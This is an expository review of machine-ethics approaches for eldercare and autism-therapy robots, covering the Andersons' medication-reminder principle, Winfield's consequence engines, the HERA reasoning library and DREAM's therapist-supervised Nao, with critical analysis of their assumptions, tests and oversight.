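In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) programmed a Nao robot with an earlier principle of this kind. They believed it was the first robot to act on an ethical principle. Nao could find the patient, bring her medicine, talk to her and email the overseer. Under the principle, the robot was to challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote her welfare.

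The overseer, typically a physician, enters when the patient should take the medicine, the most harm that missing it could do, and how long that harm takes to develop. The overseer also enters the most benefit the medicine could provide and how long that benefit takes to disappear. Nao uses these entries to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated as time passes. It reminds the patient when reminding becomes preferable to not reminding, and notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. Reminding too often or notifying too early would violate the patient's autonomy.

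To apply the learned principle from the table to a simplified case, suppose that the harm from missing a painkiller grows steadily and peaks after four hours. Over that time, the harm-duty score for notifying rises from 0 to +1 and the score for not notifying falls from 0 to −1. The difference reaches 1 after two hours, so the robot might remind her before then but would notify the nurse only soon afterwards. For a medicine that only adds a little comfort, it would never notify anyone.

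The Andersons also imagined how a more capable robot, EthEl (short for "ethical elder care robot"), would spend a day. EthEl reminds a resident to take his medicine, but he is busy talking and says he will take it later. The medicine is only meant to make him more comfortable, so EthEl accepts the delay, carries on with its rounds, and fetches a book for someone. By the time EthEl reminds him again, a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in much pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder. EthEl explains why it can't accept another postponement, gets no answer, and goes to tell a nurse. Its batteries are then running low, so it returns to its charger because its duty to maintain itself now outweighs its other duties.

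Part of this vision was later implemented. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) scored six possible actions on seven duties, and "remind" ranked highest in its example. *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz) explains that the robot sorts its actions by using the learned principle to compare them in pairs, then carries out the highest-ranked one. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports both a simulated and a physical version. Because the principle ranks everything the robot could do, ethical considerations can lead it to help someone as well as stop it from doing something wrong.

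The ranking can only be as good as the scores. The Nao version took its scores from the physician's estimates and had no input for the patient's own reasons. A woman who refuses a tablet because the last one made her sick gets the same scores as a woman who refuses because she is watching television, unless someone updates the estimates. The test scenario also assumed a competent adult patient, which excludes many of the hardest refusals in elder care.

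### Do the ethicists agree?

The Andersons evaluated GenEth's principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test, which compares the software's answers with those of ethicists. Five ethicists judged 28 dilemmas about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They gave the same answer as the software 123 out of 140 times (88%), and no majority disagreed with it on any dilemma.

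This is weaker evidence than it first appears. One of the five ethicists was the project's own and agreed with the software every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, about 85%. GenEth had also learned its principles from about 60% of the 28 dilemmas, so agreement on those mostly shows that the other ethicists shared the original verdicts. Only about 11 dilemmas, spread over four subjects, were new to the software.

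The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Anderson and Anderson respond that nobody is likely to give an autonomous system such a sensitive job, but a robot that reminds a competent patient for the third time is also trying to change her mind.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to using ethicists' intuitions altogether. They argue that intuitions shift with morally irrelevant details of a situation, and that professional ethicists' intuitions are not clearly better than anyone else's. They concede that the review they cite for the second claim compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. The Andersons hold that people who have thought long and deeply about ethics are better judges than most. They also expect more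 agreement about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat one another, and they say machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have no way to opt out, since not choosing is also a choice. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, similarly expects that a care system will have to regulate its own behaviour morally in many situations. The medication case supports them because designers would normally have a robot pass a disputed decision to a human, but here telling a human is one of the two disputed actions.

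Their other objection is that the Andersons misunderstand autonomy. For Hooker and Kim, violating someone's autonomy means interfering with what she plans to do, for example by coercing or injuring her. Notifying the supervisor doesn't in itself violate a patient's autonomy, because she may prefer that the supervisor doesn't find out, but this doesn't interfere with her plans. It could violate her autonomy if it made her lose privileges she planned to use. Even then, it would be acceptable if she had given informed consent beforehand, understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative to agreeing.

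This definition is probably too narrow for elder care. A woman whose robot reports her every refusal has less control over her own affairs, even if she can still do everything she had planned that day. But prior consent is a good practical idea, because it lets the patient decide about notification before there is a conflict. A designer could add prior consent to the Andersons' system as another feature of a case.

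Hooker and Kim also worry about cases where violating one person's autonomy would benefit thousands, such as a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please its shareholders. They argue that the score for violating her autonomy would have to grow with the number of people who gain. GenEth doesn't add up scores, but its medication principle still lets a large enough benefit override autonomy without limit. This is tolerable only because the patient whose autonomy is overridden is also the person who benefits.

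### Bending rules and tuning character

Ramanayake and Nallur keep explicit rules but let the robot break one for the user's good. Rules written in advance usually fit one setting. A robot that learns from the people around it can adapt to local habits, but nobody can guarantee that what it learns is ethical. Their compromise, pro-social rule bending, is modeled on how people make exceptions. A care assistant may know that residents should be in bed by ten and still let one of them finish a phone call with her daughter. The robot follows the rules by default, but also checks whether an exception would serve the user better. In their simulations, this approach better supported the user's autonomy without sacrificing her welfare.

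Ramanayake and Nallur's 2024 design gives the robot a "character", an idea from virtue ethics. Virtue ethics judges conduct by the traits of a good person, such as kindness or courage, rather than by rules or outcomes alone. The robot's character consists of settings that people can adjust to influence how it resolves a conflict. The settings are adjustable because ethical expectations vary from place to place, and building a new robot for each place would be hard. Ramanayake and Nallur demonstrated the design in a simulated elder-care environment, where the robot deals with situations such as the resident not taking her tablet. Changing the robot's character changed how it treated her, and they asked ethicists to look for shortcomings in its responses.

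Small adjustments to the Andersons' medication principle can change when the robot reports a refusal, even if the patient, the medicine and the sensor data stay the same. If the benefit threshold in the second condition drops from 3 to 1 and the matching limit in the third tightens from −3 to −1, the robot now reports the patient in the middle row of the table, who gave up only a little comfort. If both benefit thresholds are removed instead, the robot respects her refusal even when she loses a large benefit, and notifies the overseer only to prevent harm.

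Tuning therefore helps a robot meet different ethical expectations, but doesn't settle which setting is right. It also makes testing harder, because a robot that behaves acceptably with one character may not with another. Tests with a simulated resident can show that a setting has the intended effect on the robot, but not how a real resident would feel about being reported or whether she would start hiding her tablets.

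### Where the numbers should come from

One option is to ask the people who would live and work with the robot. The European project ACCOMPANY developed a robot companion for mentally able older people who lived alone and were becoming frail. Its ethicists, Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, first proposed six values for such robots: autonomy, safety, enablement, independence, privacy and social connectedness. They distinguished autonomy, the capacity to make one's own choices, from independence, the ability to act on them without much help. They argued that autonomy should override the other values in a conflict.

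Draper and Sorell (2016), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, then tested whether potential users and carers saw it the same way. They ran 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with 123 participants in total: older people, informal carers such as relatives, and paid carers. The groups discussed four invented people:

- Maria, 78, has leg ulcers and should walk more, but she ignores the robot's prompts and tells her nurse that she is moving around.
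- Frank, 89, talks about fishing with one old friend, and his daughter wants the robot to get him to join an online forum.
- Nina, 70, has become rude since her stroke, and her robot refuses to help until she says please.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot. His daughters-in-law want it to alert them to every fall, and they want the poker blocked.

Participants tended to agree that autonomy often comes first but that safety sometimes outweighs it. The groups differed in how far they would defer to the user. Older people tended to think the user's wishes should prevail if nobody could find a compromise. Informal carers relied on persuasion but accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers were generally less willing to concede, and one would have told Louis that fall alerts were the minimum condition for supporting him at home.

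In Maria's case, healing an ulcer could easily count as a large benefit, and the Andersons' second condition would then put it above her wish to stay in her chair. Many of the older participants would probably have set the threshold higher than the ethicists did. One also disliked the idea of the robot recording that Maria hadn't moved and exposing her lie, calling it "very Big Brother-ish".

Participants spent much of their effort looking for ways to avoid the conflict. A paid carer suggested letting Maria reschedule her exercise a little so it wouldn't clash with other things she wanted to do. The Andersons' method can rank such an option only if someone has put it on the robot's list. Many participants also doubted that a robot could persuade or negotiate as a human carer does. Some liked that it never gets tired of asking, but others pointed out that wearing someone down is coercion.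 They wanted a limit on how long the robot could press Maria, and worried that she might become dehydrated if it refused to fetch water until she walked.

These results support giving autonomy a lot of weight, but they don't supply a threshold. Draper and Sorell chose not to count opinions or generalise from them. The scenarios were designed to bring the six values into conflict, and the researchers coded the transcripts for those six, so it's not surprising that they found them. The participants were also responding to stories and had not lived with such a robot.

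Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, asked about a robot with a more specific job, which would find nursing-home residents, remind them of therapy appointments and accompany them there. They interviewed 23 people: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Participants first said what mattered to them in each of the robot's six tasks, then chose the three most important values for each task from a set of 14 cards.

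Their answers covered safety, trust, care, privacy and autonomy, as well as calmness and collaboration, which Zhong and Schmiedel consider under-researched. Neither of these last two is among the three duties in the Andersons' medication example, and collaboration was also missing from the cards. A study of five residents from one home can show that a list of duties is incomplete, but not how much weight each duty deserves. The residents' answers were collected separately for each task, which also suggests that a single setting for the whole robot may be too crude, since someone might want firm reminders about appointments and none about how she spends the rest of the day.

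Zhong and Schmiedel also describe research by a different Kim and colleagues, who presented two dilemmas to caregivers and medical staff. The two groups reached similar decisions about an older person who ignores a robot's medication reminders, which supports the Andersons' hope for agreement in narrow domains. They disagreed about a bathroom camera that detects falls. Medical staff worried about dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed observation to do their job. The researchers used these findings to design software that analyses joint movement instead of storing camera data. As with Maria's exercise schedule, a new option eased the conflict without requiring agreement on weights.

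The result can depend on who is asked. In a separate study that Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, experts from the care-service and care-robot industries ranked technological innovation and benefits to labour and health highest, and autonomy lower. If a manufacturer based its default settings on that ranking, the robot's priorities would be nearly the opposite of the ACCOMPANY participants'.

The same problem continues after delivery, because someone has to control the settings. If Louis's daughters-in-law control them, they can tune the robot's character to win the family argument about poker and falls. If Louis alone controls them, he can turn off the alerts and could again lie on the floor for hours, as he once did in the scenario, and his relatives would have to look after him again. A sensible default would be to let a competent user choose the settings, within limits for serious harm that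 she and her carers agree on in advance. Some ACCOMPANY participants reasoned this way, assuming that people who accept a robot also accept what they have agreed it will do. One added that this held only if the woman had a real choice and wasn't told that she would have to go into care if she refused the robot.

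## Predicting consequences before the robot acts

The Andersons' medication robot used estimates of harm that a physician had entered beforehand. That works for a drug with known effects, but nobody can enter in advance how much danger a resident will be in if she keeps walking towards an open stairwell and the robot stays where it is. The consequence engines that Alan Winfield's group built in Bristol calculate this kind of danger as the situation arises.

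### The consequence engine as an algorithm

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe an engine that runs alongside the base controller, which can also work without it. One cycle goes like this:

1. A tracking system supplies the current position and heading of the robot and of any people nearby, and the engine sets up its simulation to match.
2. The engine takes one of the robot's possible next actions and simulates the robot carrying it out while the people keep moving.
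3. An evaluator gives the predicted outcome a danger score for the robot and another for each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. The engine repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other possible action.
5. A rule compares the scores, and the engine passes the weighted actions to the base controller, which selects one.

In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four options.

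| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | they collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | the person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the action least dangerous for the person. Here the robot moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, which an ordinary collision check would have forbidden. The engine also scores standing still, so it can account for harm from inaction.

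The rule considers the robot's own safety only when the person's scores are equal. Taken literally, it would have the robot wreck itself to lower her danger from 2 to 1. That may be fine for a cheap robot, but less so for one that other residents also rely on.

The engine has to finish before the situation changes. The group's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, each cycle lasted half a second, and the engine looked 10 seconds ahead, so the number of actions it could test was

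$$\frac{600 \times 0.5\ \text{s}}{10\ \text{s}} = 30$$

Winfield and colleagues used these on a 6-by-5 grid of points the robot could move to. They also replaced the hand-written scores with a formula that favours points near the robot's goal. If the simulation predicts danger for someone, the formula favours points near that person even more strongly.

The small e-puck robot couldn't run the simulator, so a laptop ran it and communicated with the robot over WiFi. Overhead cameras tracked everyone's position, and the researchers programmed the hole's location into the simulation, so the state estimate was close to perfect in these tests.

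### One robot in danger, then two

A second e-puck stood in for the person. It drove straight ahead, swerved away from obstacles and could not detect the hole, which existed only in software.

In the first trial, the robot with the engine was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, it left its route to intercept the stand-in, which swerved away from the hole, and then went on to its goal. This worked in every run, though the researchers don't report how many there were. The third trial had two stand-ins, both heading for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one in about 58% and both in 9%. It rescued neither in about 14 runs.

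Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, describes one of these failures as "really great dithering". The engine did not favour either stand-in, so the robot tried to reach both and reached neither in time. The successes came from noise, because the stand-ins never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment. The engine therefore sometimes detected one danger first, and the robot was already on its way when the second appeared.

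Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for breaking ties because they thought such a rule needed an ethical basis rather than an engineering one. This is reasonable if the question is whom to save, but part of the problem is that the engine starts each cycle with no record of its choice half a second earlier. Staying with whichever stand-in the robot first moved towards would probably have saved at least one of them more often, and it doesn't require a view about whose life matters more. An ethicist might reply that "first come, first served" is also a policy that somebody should approve. A care robot would face a milder version of this problem whenever two residents called for help at once.

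The lack of memory also has an advantage. The engine assumes the stand-in will continue in a straight line at its current speed, which is never quite true, but each cycle starts from the latest tracking data, so the prediction error shrinks as the robot gets closer.

*Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reviews two related experiments. In the first, a robot with a consequence engine went down a corridor in which five simpler robots were moving around. It travelled slightly further than a robot that only reacted to obstacles, but none of the others came within its safety distance. In the second, two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on. They passed without difficulty in four of five runs. In the fifth, each engine predicted that the other robot would keep going straight, so both robots turned towards the same side and got in each other's way,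 as pedestrians sometimes do. The straight-line assumption failed because the other robot was also making predictions, as people constantly do.

### A humanoid that follows orders up to a point

In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield put a similar engine on a Nao robot and used a second Nao as the stand-in. They based the design on the simulation theory of cognition, according to which thinking about an action uses the same mental processes as carrying it out. Citing evidence that people consider only two or three strategies at a time, they had the robot compare at most five destinations: the two marked locations in the arena and three points on the stand-in's predicted path. The robot inferred the stand-in's destination from the direction of its gaze.

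The robot's model of the person consists of four assumptions. She walks straight to her goal, she is less safe the closer she gets to the dangerous location, she stops if the robot comes within half a metre, and she prefers the robot to follow her orders. For each option, the engine predicts her final distance $d$ from the danger, in metres, and converts it into a safety level:

$$I = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

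If $I$ is above 0.75, the option's score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot would be following her order. If $I$ is 0.75 or lower, the score is $I$ alone, so her order no longer counts. The threshold corresponds to a $d$ of about 36 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield describe the formula's values as arbitrary and report that other values gave qualitatively similar results.

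They ran four experiments and plotted five trials of each. When the robot's own goal was the dangerous location and nobody had given an order, it went to the safe location instead. When the stand-in ordered the robot to the dangerous location, the robot obeyed. When the stand-in walked towards danger, the robot cut it off and ended up closer to the danger than the stand-in. In the last experiment, the stand-in ordered the robot to one location while walking towards danger at the other, and the robot intercepted the stand-in, then carried out the order. The robot could walk at 8 centimetres per second and the stand-in at only 3, which made interception much easier than it would be with a person.

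The only wish this system considers is an order about where the robot should go. The engine uses a person's chosen destination to predict where she will end up, but gives no weight to her having chosen it. If a resident decided to walk to the garden without her walking frame, the robot would block her way against her wishes.

In one variant, Winfield reports, the robot could call out "danger!" and, if the stand-in answered "ok, understood", reclassify the stand-in from irresponsible to responsible and let it walk on. This comes closer to respecting a person's choice to accept a risk knowingly, which Hooker and Kim would probably welcome. But the robot only checks for an answer. Someone with dementia may say "ok" out of politeness, and a patient whose speech is weak may not answer in time.

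Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, warn that people could use this kind of ethical layer to cause harm. They still advocate building ethical robots, but conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that preventing it will require governance frameworks backed by legislation.

### HERA and the lie to Mr. Smith

A consequence engine scores only the outcomes for people, so it gives an honest prompt and a lie the same score if both get a patient to exercise. HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents") can distinguish the two. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents it as a software library that applies several ethical principles to the same description of a situation.

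The description is a causal agency model, which someone writes by hand. It lists the available actions, their possible consequences, equations for what causes what, the value of each consequence, and what the robot intends by each action. Each action and consequence is represented by a variable that is either true or false. The ethical principles are logical formulas, and HERA checks whether each one holds in the model.

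One of their examples is a care dilemma. A robot has the task of getting the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise and eat healthy food, but he is very unmotivated. The robot could tell him that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. This is a lie, and it would work. With $a_1$ for telling the lie, the causal chain is

$$c_1 := a_1, \quad c_2 := c_1, \quad c_3 := c_2, \quad c_4 := c_3$$

where $c_1$ is his false belief, $c_2$ his motivation, $c_3$ regular exercise and $c_4$ good health. The false belief has a value of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5. The robot intends only his health.

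The utilitarian principle permits whichever option has the highest total utility. Lying gives −1 + 5 = 4 and not lying gives −5, so the robot must lie.

The Pareto principle forbids an option only if another one dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Lying is better for Mr. Smith's health, but telling the truth is better for his beliefs. Neither option dominates the other, so the robot may do either.

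The principle of double effect permits an action with a bad side effect, but not one that uses something bad as a means to something good. HERA checks five conditions, and the lie meets four of them: the act is neutral in itself (the model attaches the −1 to the false belief), the robot doesn't intend the bad consequence, it does intend a good one, and the good outweighs the bad. The fifth condition is that the bad consequence isn't a means to the good one. To check it, HERA sets $c_1$ to false and recalculates the chain. Without the false belief there is no motivation, no exercise and no good health, so the false belief is a cause of the benefit and the principle forbids the lie.

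| Principle | Lie | Don't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | permitted | forbidden |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | forbidden | not applicable |

The last entry reflects Lindner and colleagues' choice to model not acting as having no direct consequences, so there is nothing to assess under the principle.

They regard this kind of disagreement as useful. If several principles approve of a plan, more people are likely to accept it, and if the principles conflict, the robot can hesitate and ask a human. In a psychological study they cite, the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases people found morally difficult, which makes disagreement a plausible trigger for calling a nurse. The group's prototype robot, Immanuel, can also explain its verdict by naming the condition that failed. *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, by Lindner,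 Wächter and Bentzen, describes an experiment in which Immanuel discussed with participants whether lying was permissible in a given situation. The robot first expressed uncertainty, then disagreed with them and asked them to justify their view. This tests the robot as a discussion partner, which is much easier than deciding what to tell Mr. Smith.

Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that having to write the models by hand is a limitation. Their models also don't represent the people affected, so they cannot show whether the person who is harmed is also the one who benefits. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds a check for whether an action treats a particular person merely as a means. It proposes HERA for uses such as companion robots. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis (2024) describes a re-implementation of HERA called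 Juno and gives an example of a smart home that would not evacuate.

The verdict on the lie depends heavily on what the modeller includes. With these values, the utilitarian principle favours lying unless the false belief is valued below −10, twice the weight given to Mr. Smith's health. But if he finds out, feels foolish and stops exercising, good health is false whether or not the robot lies. Lying then totals −6 and honesty −5, so the principle favours honesty. The published model has no variable for his finding out and no third option, such as asking him what kind of exercise he used to enjoy.

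### From collisions to therapy

The main risks in a patient's relationship with a therapeutic robot include lost trust, humiliation and dependence. These differ from falls in ways that matter for prediction.

The effects of a therapeutic robot's actions can take weeks to appear, which makes them much slower to simulate. At 600 times real time, simulating eight weeks for a single action would take more than two hours, and simulating all 30 actions would take nearly three days. Faster computers could solve that, but late feedback is a bigger problem. The consequence engine tolerates a crude model of the person because fresh data correct it every half second. If a robot predicts that a patient will enjoy a joke about his tremor, and he is insulted but says nothing, the correction may not arrive until he cancels a session weeks later. By then the robot has made hundreds of other remarks, and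 it would be hard to tell which one did the damage.

There is also no agreed model of effects such as dependence for the robot to simulate. Such a model would have to predict how months of cheerful greetings from the robot affect a woman who lives alone, and people disagree even about how to score the result. If she talks to the robot 40 times a day, one evaluator may count that as company and another as harm. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield points out that a practical advantage of an ethics based on consequences is that a robot can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot with an ethics of duty or virtue. This advantage disappears when nobody can estimate the consequences. If a designer scores only what the simulator can predict, the robot will avoid collisions but won't take embarrassment into account.

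Vanderelst and Winfield accept that the model of the human may be the hardest part of their design, but argue that it only has to be as complex as the robot and its job require. They give examples of narrow models that already work, including one that predicts when a shop robot should approach a customer and another that estimates how comfortable a patient is while a nursing robot lifts her out of bed. This is a good answer for robots with narrow physical or social tasks, but it is less convincing for a companion robot, whose job is open-ended conversation. Bremner and colleagues, who include Winfield, call the model of the person in their later design a "crude form of theory of mind". *Artificial consciousness*, an article on AI systems inspired by theories of consciousness, identifies the need to build such models as the weakness of the whole approach.

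Testing is harder too. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, checking whether a consequence engine's ethical judgements are correct already takes expensive and careful experiments. The Bristol group could send robots towards a hole 33 times without hurting anyone, but a robot can't stand in for a person who feels humiliated. An experiment that measured loss of trust by causing it in patients would be hard to justify.

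A recent proposal tries to deal with gradual harm of the kind that Ramnauth and colleagues describe. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, object that governors and consequence engines judge only single actions or short plans. Their filter calculates a deviation at each step,

$$\Psi = \sum_i \alpha_i \max(0, -\phi_i)$$

and keeps track of the accumulated amount. Here $\phi_i$ measures how well the system satisfies norm $i$, with a negative value for a violation, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that norm. Their results are illustrative and don't involve patients. A step that violates no norm contributes exactly zero, so a thousand replies that are each acceptable still add up to zero. The filter would notice growing dependence only if its description of the situation already included a measure of dependence, which is the missing piece again.

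A robot might instead learn what people value by observing them, and Lindner and colleagues extend HERA to do this. Their robot assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something that is good as something that isn't, so hearing something praised once raises its confidence that the thing is good from 50% to 80%. This is sensible if people praise what is good for them, but a lonely user may well praise a robot most warmly for flattery that keeps her at home.

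Short-term reactions are more realistic to predict. A therapy robot could predict whether a child will look back at it within five seconds if it repeats a prompt, compare the prediction with what the child does, and adjust its model after every attempt. It could then stop prompting a child who is likely to get upset. The robot would need a separate model for each child, or something close to it, because a turned-away face can mean boredom in one child and concentration in another.

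## Therapist supervision of robots for autistic children

Turning away can also mean that a child refuses to continue. The European project DREAM relied on a therapist to watch the session for such refusals and overrule the robot when necessary. In its clinical work in Cluj-Napoca, Romania, a Nao robot practised imitation, turn-taking and joint attention with young autistic children.

### Why not remote control or full autonomy

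Remote control lets a robot seem socially skilled without much artificial intelligence, but Esteban, Baxter and colleagues (2017) point out in *How to Build a Supervised Autonomous System for Robot-Enhanced Therapy for Children* that it requires an extra person in every session. A remote-controlled robot also doesn't record how the child performs, so therapists have to review the session afterwards.

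Full autonomy would remove that work, but they considered it neither realistic nor desirable. Every action in a therapy session must suit the treatment goal, the child's state and what has just happened, and no robot will always choose actions that do.

The robot's designers chose supervised autonomy, which lets the therapist veto any action. They also hoped the robot would take over enough of the session for one therapist to oversee several children at once. These aims conflict because a therapist who is ready to stop any action has to follow one child closely.

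### What the system could see

The child sat at a table fitted with three colour cameras and two Kinect sensors, which also measure depth. Software estimated where the child was looking, tracked her joints to recognise actions such as waving, classified her facial expression, followed the toys on the table and processed speech.

A second part of the system assessed her behaviour in two stages. The first gave a probability for each behaviour that the therapists had defined, rather than picking only the most likely one. The second used these probabilities and the history of the session to estimate her engagement, her motivation and how well she was doing. The software learned from recordings that therapists had labelled. It could also report that it recognised nothing, which is useful because the system can request help from a human.

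Esteban and colleagues list several limits. The child had to face the table, and large overlaps between bodies confused the joint tracking. The software could follow toys only against a plain background, such as a white table. Speech recognition worked only in English, although the clinical work was in Romania.

Facial expressions were harder still. Under real-life conditions, the software recognised 63.71% of them correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing among six emotions. Recognition was difficult partly because children often showed several emotions at once, in which case there may be no single correct label.

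The average probably hides a worse problem. According to Esteban and colleagues, the software recognised happiness better than other expressions. Suppose that six emotions are equally common and the software gets 90% of happy faces right. Its average for the other five is then

$$\frac{6 \times 63.71\% - 90\%}{5} \approx 58\%$$

Those five include fear, anger and sadness, which a therapist most needs to know about.

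Supervision can fail when the robot's choice and the therapist's information share the same error. If the software misclassifies a frightened child as engaged, the robot proposes the next exercise and the therapist's screen shows an engaged child, which seems to confirm the proposal. The therapist can catch the mistake only by looking at the child.

### Three layers and a missing alarm

*A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* describes a robot whose behaviour comes from three layers of software. The reactive layer makes the robot seem alive by having it blink, make small movements and look towards whatever catches its attention. This layer also responds to events such as a fall. The therapist can switch off reactions that would be wrong for a particular child, such as a negative response when the child pushes the robot.

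The deliberative layer followed, step by step, a script that therapists had written. If the child seemed to lose interest, it paused the script, tried to regain her attention and then resumed.

Esteban and colleagues designed the third layer for self-monitoring. It would raise an alarm when a technical limitation or an ethical issue prevented the robot from acting. The robot would then switch to neutral behaviour, since suddenly freezing might look unnatural to the child, and ask the therapist for help. An override by the therapist would count as an external alarm.

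In 2019, the DREAM team reported that in practice this layer kept a log and was connected to the screen on which the therapist could overrule the robot. The rule-based alarm for technical limitations and ethical issues was still planned for future applications.

The earlier plan for DREAM by Cao and colleagues included ethical rules that would check the robot's behaviours before it moved. In the working system, the ethical safeguards were the scripts and settings therapists chose beforehand and their attention during the session. A log only lets people study a bad decision after it has happened. The difference between the plan and the working system matters for anyone who cites DREAM as evidence for ethical control software.

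The therapist's screen listed the script on the left and alternative robot actions on the right, along with a graphic of the child's behaviour, engagement and performance. A different Nao system, described in *Understanding Emotions in Children with Developmental Disabilities during Robot Therapy Using EDA*, shows some of this information on the robot itself. The light of the robot's eyes indicates which emotion it has recognised, so the therapist can check its interpretation while looking towards the child. She can also take over with a numeric keypad.

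### Can a busy therapist veto every action?

DREAM's method for learning from the therapist is called SPARC, short for "supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies". It works like this:

1. The learning algorithm selects an action based on the state of the robot, the child and their surroundings.
2. The screen shows the proposed action to the therapist.
3. The therapist has a short time window in which to choose a different one.
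4. If she does, the robot carries out her choice. If she does nothing, it carries out its own.
5. In both cases, the algorithm uses her decision to improve its later proposals.

Esteban and colleagues had a good reason for this design, because ordinary reinforcement learning tries out actions to see which ones work, and here a child would be subjected to the bad ones. They cite two studies of SPARC. In the first, the supervisor's workload was lower when the robot was learning. In the second, SPARC learned faster and more safely than a method in which the human only rewards the robot.

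*Personalized Behaviour Models* (2022), a survey of robots that adapt to their users, describes the DREAM robot as asking for the therapist's feedback before it acts. In SPARC, however, the robot goes ahead if the therapist doesn't respond before the time window closes, even if she was just picking up a dropped toy. The algorithm also treats her silence as agreement, so a distracted therapist can teach the robot to repeat a mistake.

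The survey adds that the system learned from all the children's data together, so it had no separate model of each child.

To see how much a veto can catch, let $N$ be the number of actions the robot proposes in a session, $e$ the share that are unsuitable, and $d$ the share of unsuitable proposals that the therapist stops in time. Then

$$\text{unsuitable actions carried out} = N \times e \times (1 - d)$$

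Suppose a robot proposes an action every ten seconds, or 60 in a ten-minute session. A therapist who takes three seconds to check each proposal would spend three of those ten minutes looking at the screen. If 5% of the proposals are unsuitable and she stops 80% of those, an average of 0.6 unsuitable actions per session get through. If the robot learns and only 2% of its proposals are unsuitable, but she has come to trust it and stops only 40% of the unsuitable ones, the average rises to 0.72, leaving the child slightly worse off even though the robot has improved a lot.

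The DREAM team could estimate both $e$ and $d$ by having therapists review recorded sessions and mark the proposals that someone should have stopped. Counting overrides isn't enough, because a low count could mean either that the robot made few bad proposals or that the therapist missed them.

One remedy would be to require the therapist's approval before the robot takes riskier actions. The robot could still praise a correct answer unless the therapist objects, but it would need approval to repeat a prompt to a child who has turned away. Requiring approval for every action would slow the session too much, because the exercises depend on quick feedback on what the child does, and the robot's slow reactions were already a problem.

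The DREAM team asked four therapists, who had used the system for an average of six months, to rate it by email on a five-point scale. Their ratings averaged 4.1 for usefulness, 4.2 for ease of use and 3.8 for ease of learning, though the ratings for ease of learning ranged from 2 to 5. The therapists also wanted more accurate recognition and a simpler screen, the two changes that would most help them supervise.

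The team acknowledged that most users would be unable to meet the full system's technical requirements, and built a simpler tablet version. The caregiver can control the robot while staying next to the child, which should make it easier to notice when the child refuses. *DREAM Lite* describes how clinicians tested the project's protocols with the simplified system in real-life settings.

### The clinical results

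The first clinical phase used remote control to imitate the behaviour planned for the supervised robot. Eleven autistic children aged three to five took part. Each had six to eight baseline sessions with a person who gave no feedback, then eight sessions with a human partner and eight with the robot, in random order. Another adult always mediated between the child and the partner.

In turn-taking, the robot did as well as the human partner or better, especially with children who started with weaker skills. Most children showed similar joint attention with either partner, and they did better when the robot gave more prompts. In imitation, Esteban and colleagues found that the robot seemed less effective than the human, but most of the children already imitated well at baseline and had little room to improve.

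During imitation, the children looked at the robot more than at the human partner. They also showed more positive emotion with the robot in the imitation and joint attention tasks. But helpful and unhelpful behaviours both tended to be more frequent with the robot, so livelier sessions were not always better. Because a person controlled the robot, this phase did not test supervised autonomy.

*Assisted Robots in Therapies for Children with Autism in Early Childhood* (Gómez-Espinosa, Moreno and Pérez-de la Cruz, 2024) summarises a study by David and colleagues that used this design for joint attention with five children. The study ended with four extra sessions of whichever treatment had worked better for each child. Clinicians could copy this step, which is a sensible way to handle such varied responses.

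The second phase tested the supervised system in a randomised trial. By 2019, the team had recruited 27 children and 21 had completed the full programme. Both groups improved, and the amount of improvement did not differ significantly between them. The table gives the improvement for both groups together as partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the remaining variation in scores explained by the change over time.

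| Task | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.47 |
| Turn-taking: saying what one likes | 0.15 |
| Turn-taking: continuing a pattern | 0.29 |
| Turn-taking: sorting items into categories | 0.32 |
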